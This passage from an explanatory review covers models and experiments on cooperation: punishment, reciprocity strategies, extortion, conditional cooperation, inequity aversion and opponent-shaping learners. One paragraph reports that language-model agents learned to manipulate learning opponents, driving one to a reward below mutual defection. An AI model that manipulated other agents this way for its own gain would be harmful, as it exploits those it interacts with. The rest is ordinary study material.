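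A short calculation gives the mixture. With groups of five, a contribution cost of 1, a multiplier of 3 and a fund cost of 0.7, supporters always earn 2 − 0.7 = 1.3, because their own presence guarantees a fund. An opportunist earns 2 if at least one of the other four players is a supporter, and 0 otherwise. If x is the share of opportunists, the two types earn the same when

2 · (1 − x⁴) = 1.3

The solution is x = 0.77, so supporters are 23 percent of the population, but 73 percent of groups have a fund and cooperate. This works without fining non-supporters or offering the option to stay out, because a supporter's payment often determines whether the group has a fund. It does require that the fund is visible, works as promised and imposes a fine larger than the cost of contributing.

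### Refusing help to free riders

Punishment doesn't have to reduce the punisher's payoff if it consists of withholding help. *Indirect reciprocity can stabilize cooperation without the second-order free rider problem* (Panchanathan and Boyd, 2004) links a public goods game to mutual aid, and people who fail to contribute to the public good lose access to help. Contributors who refuse to help them keep what they would have given, so they gain nothing by leaving the punishment to others.

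The size of the penalty depends on how much aid a free rider loses. In the standard game, a player gains 12 tokens by free riding. If each round of mutual aid gives the recipient 5 tokens and costs the helper 1, an excluded free rider loses a net 4 tokens a round, so three rounds of exclusion cancel the gain.

*Human cooperation*, a reply to the paper, questioned whether this solved the problem. Hauert and colleagues cite that exchange and point out that such models don't explain how the norm becomes established. Refusing aid deters free riders only if enough people already offer aid and agree on who deserves it.

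### Making punishment pay

Punishers may also get their money back. *When Punishment Pays* considers repeated games in which free riders start contributing once fines make it the cheaper choice. If each token of fines leads to enough extra contributions to match it, every token spent on punishment eventually returns

e · a / (1 − a)

tokens to the punisher. With a doubled pot and groups of three, a is 0.67 and the return at e = 3 is 6 tokens. In the standard game with a = 0.4 it is 2 tokens at e = 3 but only 0.67 at e = 1, with break-even at e = 1.5. This fits the London experiment, where groups at e = 1 never caught up with the earnings of groups that couldn't punish.

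A group member who lets someone else punish earns more than the punisher, so the model predicts a mixture of punishers and non-punishers if one punisher is enough to change a free rider's behaviour. An agent that learns from its own rewards could discover the benefit of punishing if it gives enough weight to future rewards, but an agent that imitates only members of its own group would still copy the non-punishers.

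Paying people to punish is a more direct solution, but it can reduce cooperation. In the experiments in *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, one player could keep $20 or split it equally with another, and a third player could then remove $5 or $10 from the first. Among 950 participants in a single-round game, sharing was less common when the third player received a bonus for punishing than when there was no punisher. Adding an unpaid punisher made no difference to how often people shared.

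A second experiment, with 668 participants and 12 rounds, recorded how punishers behaved:

| | Punished after keeping everything | Punished after sharing equally |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid punisher | 51% | 8% |
| Paid punisher | 72% | 23% |

Keeping everything raised a person's chance of being punished by 43 percentage points when punishers were unpaid and by 49 points when they were paid. The financial incentive to share was therefore slightly stronger with paid punishers, but people shared less starting in the first round with paid punishers, before they had experienced any paid punishment.

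In a third experiment, the computer punished every participant who kept the money and none who shared. Sharing increased over eight rounds, but participants still shared less when the punisher was paid. In a fourth experiment, cooperation rose when punishers could not fine people who shared, especially if the punishers received a bonus. Participants seem to have expected paid punishers to fine them whatever they did, or to have taken the payment as a sign that the punishment had nothing to do with fairness.

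Recipients didn't anticipate the problem. When 399 of them chose their own conditions, 42.5 percent asked for a paid punisher, more than asked for an unpaid punisher or for no punisher. Their choices reduced their earnings by about 20 percent compared with playing without a punisher.

These were two-player divisions with an outside punisher, so the size of the effect may not carry over to public goods games. The bonus also rewarded unfair punishment as much as fair punishment, and a designer could avoid this. But a simulation whose agents respond only to average fines would predict more sharing with paid punishers. Reproducing the drop in sharing requires agents whose initial expectations depend on the punisher's motives.

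### Assumed and measured values

The evolutionary models differ widely in their parameters:

| Model | Cost of contributing | Fee and fine per target | e | Mutation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boyd, Gintis, Bowles and Richerson | 0.2 | 0.2/n and 0.8/n | 4 | 0.01 |
| Hauert and colleagues | 1 | 0.3 and 1 | 3.3 | 0.001 |
| Rand and Nowak | 1 | up to 5 and up to 25 | 1 to 5 | close to 0 |
| Sigmund and colleagues, peer punishers | 1 | 0.7 and 0.7 | 1 | 0.001 or lower |

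All but the first draw new random groups from the whole population, which amounts to unlimited mixing. Hauert and colleagues find that their rare-mutation results hold for mutation rates up to roughly one divided by the population size, or 1 percent for 100 agents. This is far below the rate of switching measured in people.

The values of e are mostly within the range that experimenters have used, but they don't show how much the simulated punishers spend. If a contribution is scaled to 20 tokens, a punisher in the model by Hauert and colleagues pays 6 tokens to fine each free rider. In Boston, participants spent an average of 2.74 tokens on each of the worst offenders.

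The difference is larger at e = 1. Peer punishers in the model by Sigmund and colleagues pay the equivalent of 14 tokens per free rider. In the first half of the London experiment, participants at e = 1 spent about 2 tokens per round on all their targets combined, and contributions fell. The model sustains cooperation at e = 1, where the participants didn't, largely because its punishers can't choose to spend less.

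## Direct reciprocity between repeated partners

In a pair, a player can respond to a defection by defecting in return. This requires no fee and gives the player a higher payoff in that round than cooperating would. It also harms only the partner, whereas withholding contributions from a public good harms the whole group. Because no bystander shares the benefit of retaliating, repeated pairs avoid the second-order free-rider problem. To sustain cooperation, they need a high enough chance of meeting again and some way to recover from mistakes.

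### Strategies as four probabilities

A memory-one strategy is a list of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each outcome of the last round. The outcomes are CC, CD, DC and DD, where C is cooperation, D is defection and the player's own move comes first. All entries below except Grim follow Nowak (2026), *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*.

| Strategy | CC | CD | DC | DD | In words |
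|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | copies the partner's last move |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 1 | q | 1 | q | forgives a defection with probability q |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | repeats its move if the partner cooperated, otherwise switches |
| Grim | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | cooperates until somebody defects, then defects forever |

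Grim fits this form only if nobody makes mistakes. Each strategy also needs a first move, which is cooperation for every strategy here except always-defect. When two memory-one players meet, the probability of each outcome in a round depends only on the outcome of the previous round. A program can therefore calculate how often each outcome occurs in the long run, and from that both players' average payoffs, without simulating the rounds.

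### How much future cooperation needs

Let δ be the chance that a pair plays another round. Against tit-for-tat in the donation game, a player who defects saves c now. If there is a next round, the partner defects in it and the player loses b. Defecting therefore doesn't pay if δb ≥ c, or

δ ≥ c/b

Comparing permanent defection with permanent cooperation gives the same condition. Defection earns b once and nothing afterwards, while cooperation earns b − c per round for an expected 1/(1 − δ) rounds. With b = 3 and c = 1, the threshold for δ is 1/3, where both plans have an expected payoff of 3.

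Generosity weakens the deterrent. A partner who forgives with probability q withholds only (1 − q)b on average, so the highest safe generosity is 1 − c/(δb). If the game never ends, this becomes

q ≤ 1 − c/b

*Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games* (Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi, 2026) provides a quick way to check the second formula. Against a strategy that reacts only to its partner's last move, no strategy does better than the best unconditional strategy. Always cooperating earns b − c per round and always defecting earns qb. With b = 3 and c = 1, the two payoffs are equal at q = 2/3. If δ is 0.75, the limit on q falls to 5/9, so a modeller who uses 2/3 in short games makes defection profitable.

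### One mistake

Tit-for-tat has no way to recover from an error. In this sequence, player 1 defects by accident in round 2:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | C | D | C | D | C | D |
| Player 2 | C | C | D | C | D | C |

The players take turns defecting until another mistake occurs, which can lead to mutual cooperation or mutual defection. With b = 3 and c = 1, each player averages 1 per round while they alternate, instead of the 2 they would get from mutual cooperation.

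Generous tit-for-tat with q = 2/3 has a two-thirds chance of ending the cycle in round 3. Win-stay, lose-shift takes one round longer but is certain to recover if no further mistake occurs, with both players defecting in round 3 and cooperating in round 4. However, it cooperates every second round with a partner who always defects. It also needs a higher δ to sustain cooperation, because it punishes for only one round before cooperating again. Without errors, δ must exceed c/(b − c), which is 1/2 in this example.

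### Extortion

Some memory-one strategies, which Press and Dyson described in 2012 as zero-determinant strategies, fix a linear relationship between the two players' long-run payoffs. An extortionate strategy ensures that its user earns χ times as much as the partner, with χ above 1. In the donation game its four probabilities are

- after CC: 1 − φ(χ − 1)(b − c)
- after CD: 1 − φ(χb + c)
- after DC: φ(b + χc)
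- after DD: 0

where φ is a positive constant small enough to keep all four between 0 and 1. With b = 3, c = 1, χ = 2 and φ = 0.1, they are 0.8, 0.3, 0.5 and 0. A partner who always cooperates earns about 1.14 per round, and the extortioner earns 2.29. The partner can't do better, because the partner's earnings can rise only if the extortioner's rise twice as much. At χ = 1 the players earn the same, and tit-for-tat is one such strategy, as *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) shows.

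People don't fully give in to extortionate partners. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, matched participants with either an extortionate or a generous co-player. The extortioners out-earned every human they met but earned less than the generous co-players did. Participants held back some cooperation, which reduced their own earnings and the extortioner's even more.

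Extortion also does poorly in a population where players copy successful strategies, because extortioners meet each other more often as they spread and earn nothing when they do. *From extortion to generosity, the evolution of zero-determinant strategies* (2013) finds that generous strategies succeed instead, even against opponents with longer memories.

### When imitators learn to reciprocate

Whether cooperation evolves depends heavily on population size and mutation rate. Nowak simulates agents that use the copying formula from the first section and play games with no final round. With 100 agents and a mutation rate of 0.0001, payoffs stay low in many donation games. With 1,000 agents and a rate of 0.01, memory-one agents reach full cooperation in every prisoner's dilemma where full cooperation gives the highest total payoff.

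Cooperation usually breaks down because reciprocators drift towards excessive leniency, which lets defectors invade. In a large population, frequent mutation maintains a mixture of strategies that slows this drift. It also produces strategies similar to tit-for-tat, which bring a defecting population back to cooperation. With strong selection and 1,000 agents, the population cooperates nearly all the time at mutation rates between 0.005 and 0.05. Above that range, random changes overwhelm selection. The 25 percent rate of switching in the grid experiments would be far above it.

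### How often people cooperate

In laboratory experiments, the game may end at random after any round, so the future is uncertain. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pools 157,170 choices by 2,415 participants from 15 papers. Participants played many matches, each a series of rounds with one partner. The table gives fitted rates of first-round cooperation for payoffs equivalent to b/c = 3.

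| Chance of another round | 0.105 | 0.5 | 0.895 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First match | 49% | 55% | 62% |
| Seventh match | 30% | 49% | 69% |
| Fifteenth match | 20% | 50% | 81% |

The prospect of further rounds with the same partner has little effect on cooperation at first, but a large effect once participants have played 15 matches. Experiments from the 1970s and 1980s found that repetition had weak effects, probably because each participant played only one match under each set of rules. A modeller who compares trained agents with people should therefore use data from experienced players.

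The c/b condition predicts where cooperation fails better than where it succeeds. In the fifteenth match, 17 percent of participants cooperated in the first round when cooperation could not be an equilibrium, compared with 53 percent when it could. In Dal Bó and Fréchette's own experiment, reported in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, cooperation also fell to low levels with experience wherever the condition was not met.

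A stricter test allows for doubt about the partner. Suppose the partner is equally likely to play Grim or to always defect. Playing Grim then beats always defecting if

δ ≥ 2c/(b + c)

With b = 3 and c = 1, requiring risk dominance raises the threshold for δ from 1/3 to 1/2. In the fifteenth match, first-round cooperation was 63 percent in treatments that met this condition and 20 percent in the others. Among the treatments that met it, cooperation was high only where they did so by a wide margin. At δ = 0.75, for example, playing Grim is worthwhile for a player who believes there is at least a one-in-six chance that the partner also plays Grim.

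Participants also learned from their previous match. They were 12 percentage points more likely to start by cooperating if their partner in that match had done so, and 6 points more likely if it had lasted 15 rounds rather than 5. Generosity in a simple giving game did not predict cooperation in games where cooperation could be an equilibrium. The review concludes that people cooperate in these games mainly because they expect to benefit.

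### Estimating strategies from play

A strategy includes responses to events that may never happen. If two people cooperate throughout, their moves fit tit-for-tat, Grim and always-cooperate equally well. Researchers therefore estimate the shares of strategies in a whole group:

1. They choose a list of candidate strategies.
2. They assume that each participant uses one of them in every match, apart from occasional mistakes.
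3. For each participant and each candidate, they calculate the probability of the observed moves.
4. They find the shares and the mistake rate that make the full set of moves most likely.

If the list of strategies omits a popular one, the method assigns that strategy's users to the nearest alternative. As a check, Dal Bó and Frechette, in *Strategy choice in the infinitely repeated prisoners' dilemma*, asked participants to design strategies that would play for them. This barely changed behaviour, and according to the review, the designs agreed with the estimates.

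The next table shows estimates from experiments without noise whose payoffs correspond to a donation game. Suspicious tit-for-tat defects in the first round and then plays tit-for-tat. Less common strategies make up the remainder.

| δ | b/c | Always defect | Grim | Tit-for-tat | Suspicious tit-for-tat | Always cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4 | 1.5 | 64% | 7% | 15% | 14% | 0% |
| 7/8 | 1.5 | 18% | 43% | 27% | 5% | 0% |
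| 3/4 | 2 | 30% | 21% | 40% | 9% | 0% |
| 3/4 | 3.5 | 14% | 32% | 39% | 2% | 0% |
| 7/8 | 4 | 6% | 12% | 15% | 0% | 24% |

Always-defect, Grim and tit-for-tat together account for most participants in 15 of the 17 treatments in the review. Win-stay, lose-shift, though prominent in evolutionary simulations, is never common. Researchers disagree about whether people follow such fixed rules. Breitmoser argued in 2015 that most experienced players randomise after the first round. Dal Bó and Fréchette reply that five fixed strategies match every choice in 84 percent of later matches lasting more than one round. But matches of two or three rounds are easy to fit, which weakens this evidence.

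### What changes under noise

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), had 384 participants play with δ = 7/8 while the computer sometimes reversed their moves. Players saw what their partner's move turned out to be, but not what the partner had intended. These are the results at b/c = 4:

| Chance that a move is reversed | 0 | 1/16 | 1/8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in all rounds | 78% | 82% | 59% |
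| Cooperated after a partner's first defection | 42% | 77% | 66% |
| Resumed cooperation after retaliating | 19% | 47% | 32% |
| Estimated share playing tit-for-tat | 14% | 4% | 7% |
| Estimated share waiting for two or three defections in a row, then retaliating once | 0% | 66% | 29% |
| Estimated share always defecting | 7% | 5% | 23% |

With noise, people waited longer before retaliating and were more willing to resume cooperation. Many said afterwards that they had assumed a first defection was an error. Other experiments found similar results. In the review, strategies that start by cooperating and are too complex to describe with two internal states averaged 15 percent without noise and 51 percent with it. FORRT, an open-science group that tracks replications, lists one attempt to replicate the experiment by Fudenberg and colleagues, and that attempt succeeded.

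A memory-one agent can't wait for two defections in a row before retaliating, though it can imitate such patience by forgiving at random. Fudenberg and colleagues tested whether random forgiveness explained their participants' leniency and concluded that most of it came from longer memory. Participants' moves depended on what the partner had done two rounds earlier, an effect the researchers did not detect in games without noise. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (2024) shows theoretically that strategies based on a partner's last n moves can sustain full cooperation for any n.

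Lenient strategies can be exploited. A player who alternates between defecting and cooperating will only by accident trigger a strategy that waits for two defections in a row. The estimates also imply that participants departed from their own strategies in roughly 9 to 12 percent of choices in the treatments with a 1/8 error rate. A simulation of this experiment needs to include these departures as well as the computer's reversals, or the agents will be too consistent.

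### Defecting in return and paying to punish

In *Winners don't punish*, Dreber, Rand and colleagues (2008) had 104 participants play repeated prisoner's dilemmas with δ = 0.75. In some sessions, participants could only cooperate or defect. In others, they could also punish their partner, paying 1 unit to remove 4 from the partner.

Cooperating cost a player 1 unit and gave the partner 2 or 3, while defecting transferred 1 unit from the partner to the player. Switching from cooperation to defection therefore gained the player 2 units and cost the partner 3 or 4, so the effective benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) was 1.5 or 2.

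| Effective b/c | Cooperation without punishment | Cooperation with punishment | Punishment as a share of moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 21.2% | 52.4% | 7.6% |
| 2 | 43.0% | 59.7% | 5.8% |

The option to punish increased cooperation but did not significantly change average earnings. People who punished more earned less, and at the lower ratio the five highest earners never punished. High earners usually responded to defection by defecting, while low earners were more likely to punish.

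The payoffs help explain why punishment was a poor choice. If a player answers continued defection with defection, both players earn 0 per round. If the player punishes instead, the player's payoff falls to −2 and the partner's to −3. Compared with defecting, punishment therefore takes 1.5 units from the partner for each unit the punisher loses, rather than the nominal 4.

*When Punishment Pays* objects that the design differs from most punishment experiments. Players had to punish instead of cooperating, whereas in a public goods game they can contribute and then punish. In pairs, defection already targets the right person, so punishment becomes useful only in larger groups. This is a strong reason not to extend the result to public goods games. But *When Punishment Pays* goes too far in arguing that the result follows by definition. Punishers could have come out ahead if their fines had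 persuaded partners to cooperate, but that didn't happen often enough in these matches.

The matches were also short, averaging about three rounds, and Dreber and colleagues accept that punishment might raise earnings in longer games or with other payoffs. The link between punishing and low earnings is only a correlation. It persists when the comparison covers only responses to a defection, so bad luck with partners doesn't seem to explain it, but punishers may have differed in other ways.

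Another objection is that real punishers are often stronger than their targets. Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2015), in *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment*, tested this by pairing strong players with weak ones. Defectors were most likely to start cooperating if their partner cooperated. Punishment added no benefit and sometimes provoked retaliation, so the case against punishment between two partners doesn't seem to depend on equal power.

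### Why independent learners defect

Reinforcement learners have to discover reciprocity from their own rewards. An independent learner treats its partner as a fixed part of the environment. Let r be the difference between the partner's chance of cooperating after the learner cooperates and after it defects. Each act of cooperation costs c and brings an extra rb in the next round, so if the partner reacts only to the last move, cooperation pays when

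γ · r · b > c

where γ is the learner's discount factor. The value of r is 1 for tit-for-tat and 1 − q for its generous version. With b = 3, c = 1 and γ = 0.9, it has to exceed 0.37.

Two learners that begin by moving at random both face r = 0. Cooperating gets them nothing in return, so both learn to defect, and an agent that later tries cooperating meets a partner that still defects. This pattern can end if the partner by chance becomes responsive enough that cooperating yields more than defecting. The learning settings that Barfuss and Meylahn found to favour cooperation probably make this more likely.

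A second obstacle is that rewarding a partner's cooperation lowers an agent's own payoff by c, and the agent benefits only if the partner learns to cooperate more. An agent that assumes its partner will never change therefore has no reason to teach it by rewarding cooperation.

### Opponent shaping

Opponent-shaping methods remove that assumption. Foerster and colleagues introduced the idea in 2018 with LOLA, short for Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness. An ordinary learner adjusts its strategy θ₁ to increase its expected reward V₁(θ₁, θ₂) against the partner's current strategy θ₂. A LOLA agent instead increases

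V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

where Δθ₂ is the partner's predicted next learning step. Because that step depends on the rewards θ₁ gives the partner, the agent can benefit from making cooperation worthwhile for the partner. The prediction requires assumptions about how the partner learns. According to *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026), Lu and colleagues took another route in 2022 by treating the learning process itself as a larger game.

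Duque and colleagues' Advantage Alignment (2025) is simpler to compute. It uses advantages, which measure how much better a round's moves are for an agent than its usual play in that situation. With two players, the agent learns from

own advantage now + βγ · (own discounted past advantages) · (partner's advantage now)

β sets the strength of shaping and is unrelated to the intensity of selection. Suppose the agent's past advantages sum to 2 and its current move gives the partner an advantage of 3. The second term then adds 6βγ, which encourages the move. If the past sum is −2, the term subtracts 6βγ and discourages it. The agent thus learns to help its partner when its own past advantages sum to a positive number and to harm the partner when the sum is negative, which resembles direct reciprocity. The method also works with more than two agents and with incomplete information.

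But an agent can also use shaping to exploit its opponent. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), language-model agents learned to shape other learning agents in several repeated games. In one game, the shaper first reduced its cooperation sharply, then held it steady at a level that kept the opponent cooperating, and finally lowered it further. The opponent ended with an average reward of 0.1, less than it would have earned from mutual defection. The people in Hilbe and colleagues' study limited this kind of exploitation by giving up some of their own earnings. A learner that adjusts only to its own immediate rewards has no incentive to do the same, so a shaping method that exploits such learners may work less well against people.

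## Conditional cooperation and inequity aversion in groups

Direct reciprocity does not carry over well to groups, because a player can't withhold a contribution from one person alone. In the standard public goods game, withholding 20 tokens takes 8 from the free rider and 8 from each of the other contributors, who may then withhold theirs too.

Suppose three players in a group of four contribute 8 tokens each in round one, then copy the other three members' average contribution from the previous round, while the fourth never contributes. Each copier sees an average of 5.3 and contributes that in round two, then 3.6, 2.4 and 1.6 in the next three rounds. The copiers retaliate against each other, and the free rider earns more than they do in every round.

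### Response curves

Many people are conditional cooperators, who behave roughly like those copiers. They contribute more when others contribute more or when they expect others to do so. A response curve shows how much a player contributes for each possible average contribution by the rest of the group. Exact matching is a line with a slope of 1, and free riding is a flat line at zero.

Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, introduced the version of the strategy method that most later studies use. Each participant makes an ordinary contribution and also fills in a table showing how much they would contribute for each whole-number average of the other members' contributions, from 0 to 20 tokens. A die picks one member of each group of four, whose table determines their contribution, while the other three make their ordinary ones. If those three contribute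 4, 6 and 8 tokens, the fourth contributes the amount in their table for an average of 6. Any entry might count, so participants have a reason to fill in the table honestly. They play only once, so entries that rise with the others' average can't be an attempt to influence later rounds.

Of the 44 students in that experiment, 22 entered contributions that rose with the others' average, and 13 entered zero throughout. Another six entered hump-shaped schedules, with contributions that rose until the others averaged about 10 tokens and then fell. *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2009) repeated the procedure with 140 students in Zurich, and *Cooperation and Norm Enforcement* (Albrecht, Kube and Traxler, 2018) did so with 628 participants in Bonn. *Conditional cooperation* (Eichenseer and Moser, 2019) recruited 232 Americans online.

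| Study | Conditional cooperators | Free riders | Hump-shaped | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fischbacher and colleagues | 50% | 30% | 14% | 7% |
| Fischbacher and Gächter | 55% | 23% | 12% | 10% |
| Albrecht and colleagues | 61% | 21% | 9% | 10% |
| Eichenseer and Moser | 79% | 14% | 3% | 4% |

*Conditional cooperation* (Thöni and Volk, 2018) pooled 17 replications with more than 7,000 observations and reclassified them by a single set of criteria. Conditional cooperators were the largest group. *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* (Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin, 2022) gives their average share as 62 percent. People who contribute a fixed positive amount whatever others do were very rare. Eichenseer and Moser used the same criteria, so classification alone doesn't explain their high figure. An earlier American sample produced a similar share, 81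 percent.

People of the same type also vary a lot. *The sophistication of conditional cooperators* (Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy, 2022) describes an earlier reanalysis in which 551 people gave 397 different curves. Free riding and exact matching were the only curves that more than a handful of people gave. When that reanalysis grouped the curves by shape, 39 percent of people matched the others' average almost one for one. Among the Americans, 40 percent were close to exact matching, and another 39 percent raised their contributions by less than the others did.

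Most deviations from exact matching favour the player. In the first experiment, only 12 percent of the conditional cooperators' table entries were above the others' average. Across all 140 participants in the Zurich experiment, including the free riders, the average curve was

own contribution = 0.956 + 0.425 · (others' average)

The American curves were steeper, with an average slope of 0.665.

### Decay without anyone turning selfish

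A slope below 1 is enough to make cooperation decline. Suppose every player follows the Zurich curve, starts at 8 tokens, and expects the others to repeat their last contribution. Each player contributes 0.956 + 0.425 × 8, or 4.4 tokens, in round two and 0.956 + 0.425 × 4.4, or 2.8, in round three. Contributions settle near 1.7, although nobody's curve has changed and nobody is a free rider. If everyone instead matched the others' contributions exactly, contributions would stay at 8.

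Real contributions fall more slowly. After filling in the table, or before doing so in half the sessions, Fischbacher and Gächter's participants played ten rounds in groups that changed every round. They also earned money for guessing the others' average contribution correctly. Their guesses adjusted gradually:

new guess = 0.118 + 0.415 · (others' last average) + 0.569 · (old guess)

Participants also contributed more than their tables implied, usually an amount between the table entry and exact matching. The fitted rule is

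contribution = −0.473 + 0.242 · (table entry) + 0.666 · (guess)

The second row of the results below is for identical players with the average curve. They start with a guess and a contribution of 8 and follow both rules from round two. The last row is the straight-line trend in the experiment.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve only, expecting no change | 8.0 | 4.4 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
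| Gradual guesses, fitted contributions | 8.0 | 5.9 | 5.2 | 4.6 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| Trend in the experiment | 7.7 | 7.1 | 6.4 | 5.8 | 5.1 | 4.5 | 3.2 | 2.0 |

Fischbacher and Gächter ran fuller simulations to find out why contributions decline. Contributions hardly fell when simulated players updated their guesses about others gradually and matched those guesses exactly, so growing pessimism was not the cause. Giving all players the average contribution curve instead of their own made little difference until the last rounds, when the identical players' contributions stopped falling but real people's did not. Free riders speed up the decline, but it can happen without them. Near-zero contributions in the last round of a simulation or an experiment are therefore poor evidence that the players are selfish.

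### Preference or confusion

Response curves may measure misunderstanding as well as a wish to cooperate. Burton-Chellew and colleagues had 845 people fill in the table twice, once for a group of people and once for a group whose other three members were computers. The computers contributed at random and earned nothing, so contributing only cost the participant money. Yet 69 percent of participants cooperated conditionally with computers, compared with 76 percent with people, and they contributed 89 percent as much on average with computers as with people. Someone who understood the game and cared about the others would cooperate conditionally with people and contribute nothing with computers, but only 7 percent of participants did this.

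Burton-Chellew and colleagues suspect that many people mistake the game for one in which the most profitable choice depends on what the others do. They acknowledge that a habit of cooperating could also carry over to machines.

Fallucchi and colleagues defend the method with evidence from games with different payoffs. In one game, a player earns the most by contributing 7 tokens, whatever the others contribute. If the others average 3, contributing 3 instead of 7 makes everyone poorer, but someone who matches out of confusion would still contribute 3. Most exact matchers instead contributed the amount that maximised their own earnings in such cases, and matched the others only where doing so benefited the group.

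This is good evidence that most exact matchers understand the payoffs, but exact matchers were only a quarter of the participants, and the result doesn't show how they would treat computers. In the experiment by Burton-Chellew and colleagues, 10 percent of participants exactly matched people and 8 percent exactly matched computers. The curves are still useful for predicting contributions in this game, but they are weaker evidence of what people want, which a modeller needs to know to write a reward function.

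### Inequity aversion

In *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), Fehr and Schmidt proposed that people dislike unequal earnings, particularly when they are the ones behind. Player i's utility is

Uᵢ = πᵢ − [α / (n − 1)] · Σ max(πⱼ − πᵢ, 0) − [β / (n − 1)] · Σ max(πᵢ − πⱼ, 0)

Each sum runs over the other n − 1 players. The weight α applies to being behind and β to being ahead, with α ≥ β and 0 ≤ β < 1. (These letters have nothing to do with the learning rate or the intensity of selection.)

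Suppose the other three players in the standard game contribute 10 tokens each. As long as the player contributes less than 10, one more token costs the player 0.6 and gives each of the others 0.4, so the player's lead over each of them shrinks by 1. That reduction in inequality is worth β. The player therefore matches the others if

β > 1 − a

which is 0.6 in the standard game. An eleventh token would cost 0.6 and put the player behind everyone, so the player stops at 10.

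One free rider is enough to undo this. If one of the other three contributes nothing, the player's first token lowers their utility by 0.6 + α/3, where α/3 comes from falling behind the free rider. Narrowing the lead over the other two raises it by only 2β/3. Given the limits on α and β, the gain is always smaller than the loss, so the player contributes nothing.

Cheung (2012), in *New Insights into Conditional Cooperation and Punishment from a Strategy Method Experiment*, tested this by showing 123 participants each group member's contribution instead of the average. For the same average, people contributed less when the others' contributions were more unequal, as the theory predicts. However, when the others all contributed the same amount, conditional cooperators contributed less than that amount. This contradicts the formula, under which a player facing equal contributions should either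 match them fully or give nothing.

### When an inequity-averse player punishes

Suppose three players contribute 20 tokens and one contributes nothing, so each contributor is 20 tokens behind the free rider. At e = 3, a punishment point costs the punisher 1 token and narrows that gap by 2, but it also puts the punisher 1 token behind each of the other two contributors. The two effects on inequality cancel, leaving only the 1-token cost. A contributor who expects to punish alone therefore never does so, however large α is.

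If the other contributors punish too, a player who assigns one point fewer gets ahead of them and lets the free rider pull further away. Punishing is then worthwhile if (2α + 2β)/3 > 1, or

α + β > 1.5

The three contributors would each assign 2.5 points, which closes the gap completely. The total of 7.5 points is also the amount needed to stop imitators from copying the free rider. But the three might not punish at all, depending on what they expect of each other.

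Conditional cooperation depends on β, whereas punishment depends heavily on α, so a person may do one without the other. Albrecht and colleagues measured both behaviours in the same people and found that 55 percent of conditional cooperators and 32 percent of free riders punished low contributors. Thirty-five percent of conditional cooperators never punished anyone. Groups with more people who punished low contributors contributed more when the number of conditional cooperators was held constant. A modeller should therefore set both α and β for each agent, without assuming that cooperators punish.

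At e = 1, the formula predicts no punishment, but participants in the London experiment bought many points at that price, so they must have had another motive, such as anger or a wish to enforce a norm.

### How large the weights are

Each choice in a game puts a limit on a player's weights, so the shares of people making different choices give a rough distribution of β. The prisoner's dilemma with turns is useful for this. If the first player cooperates, the second can cooperate, so that both earn R, or defect and earn T while the first player gets S. The second player should return cooperation if

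β > (T − R) / (T − S)

Eichenseer and Moser used T = 30, R = 20 and S = 0, which gives a threshold of 0.33. Gächter, Lee and Sefton (2022), in *The Variability of Conditional Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, had 138 Americans play eight versions of the game with thresholds between 0.17 and 0.48.

| Observed choice | Implied weight on being ahead | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
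| Cooperated only after cooperation (Eichenseer and Moser) | β > 0.33 | 58% |
| Matched others almost exactly in the public goods game (Eichenseer and Moser) | β > 0.6 | 40% |
| Cooperated only after cooperation in all eight versions (Gächter and colleagues) | β > 0.48 | 13% |
| Defected in all eight versions (Gächter and colleagues) | β < 0.17 | 13% |

The first two rows could describe a single population, and 80 percent of the close matchers in the public goods game returned cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. But 11 percent of them always defected, which implies β below 0.33 in one game and above 0.6 in the other. The 13 percent in the third row is probably too low, since a 10 percent chance of a mistake in each version would leave only 43 percent of such people fully consistent. Even allowing for mistakes, a value of β fitted to one game may not hold in another.

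The remaining 74 percent of Gächter and colleagues' participants changed their strategy at least once. They returned cooperation less often when defecting gained them more, and more often when defecting reduced the first player's payoff more. Both patterns fit inequity aversion and count against treating conditional cooperation as a fixed trait. However, Gächter and colleagues also report that Thöni and Volk found similar shares of conditional cooperators in public goods experiments with different marginal returns. The formula predicts more conditional cooperators when the marginal return a is higher, because the threshold for β is 1 − a.

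Punishment gives a rough lower limit for α. In a group of four at e = 3, a fine is never worthwhile unless α + β exceeds 1.5, whatever the members contribute, so anyone who punishes must have α above 0.5. In the Bonn experiment, which used these rules, 47 percent of participants punished low contributors. Taking that as the share with α above 0.5 assumes that all of their punishment came from inequity aversion, which the purchases at e = 1 make doubtful. The experiment with computers raises a similar doubt about β, because inequality between people can't explain contributions that benefit nobody. Fallucchi and colleagues conclude that compliance with a social norm explains exact matching better than inequity aversion does.

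### Inequity aversion as a reward

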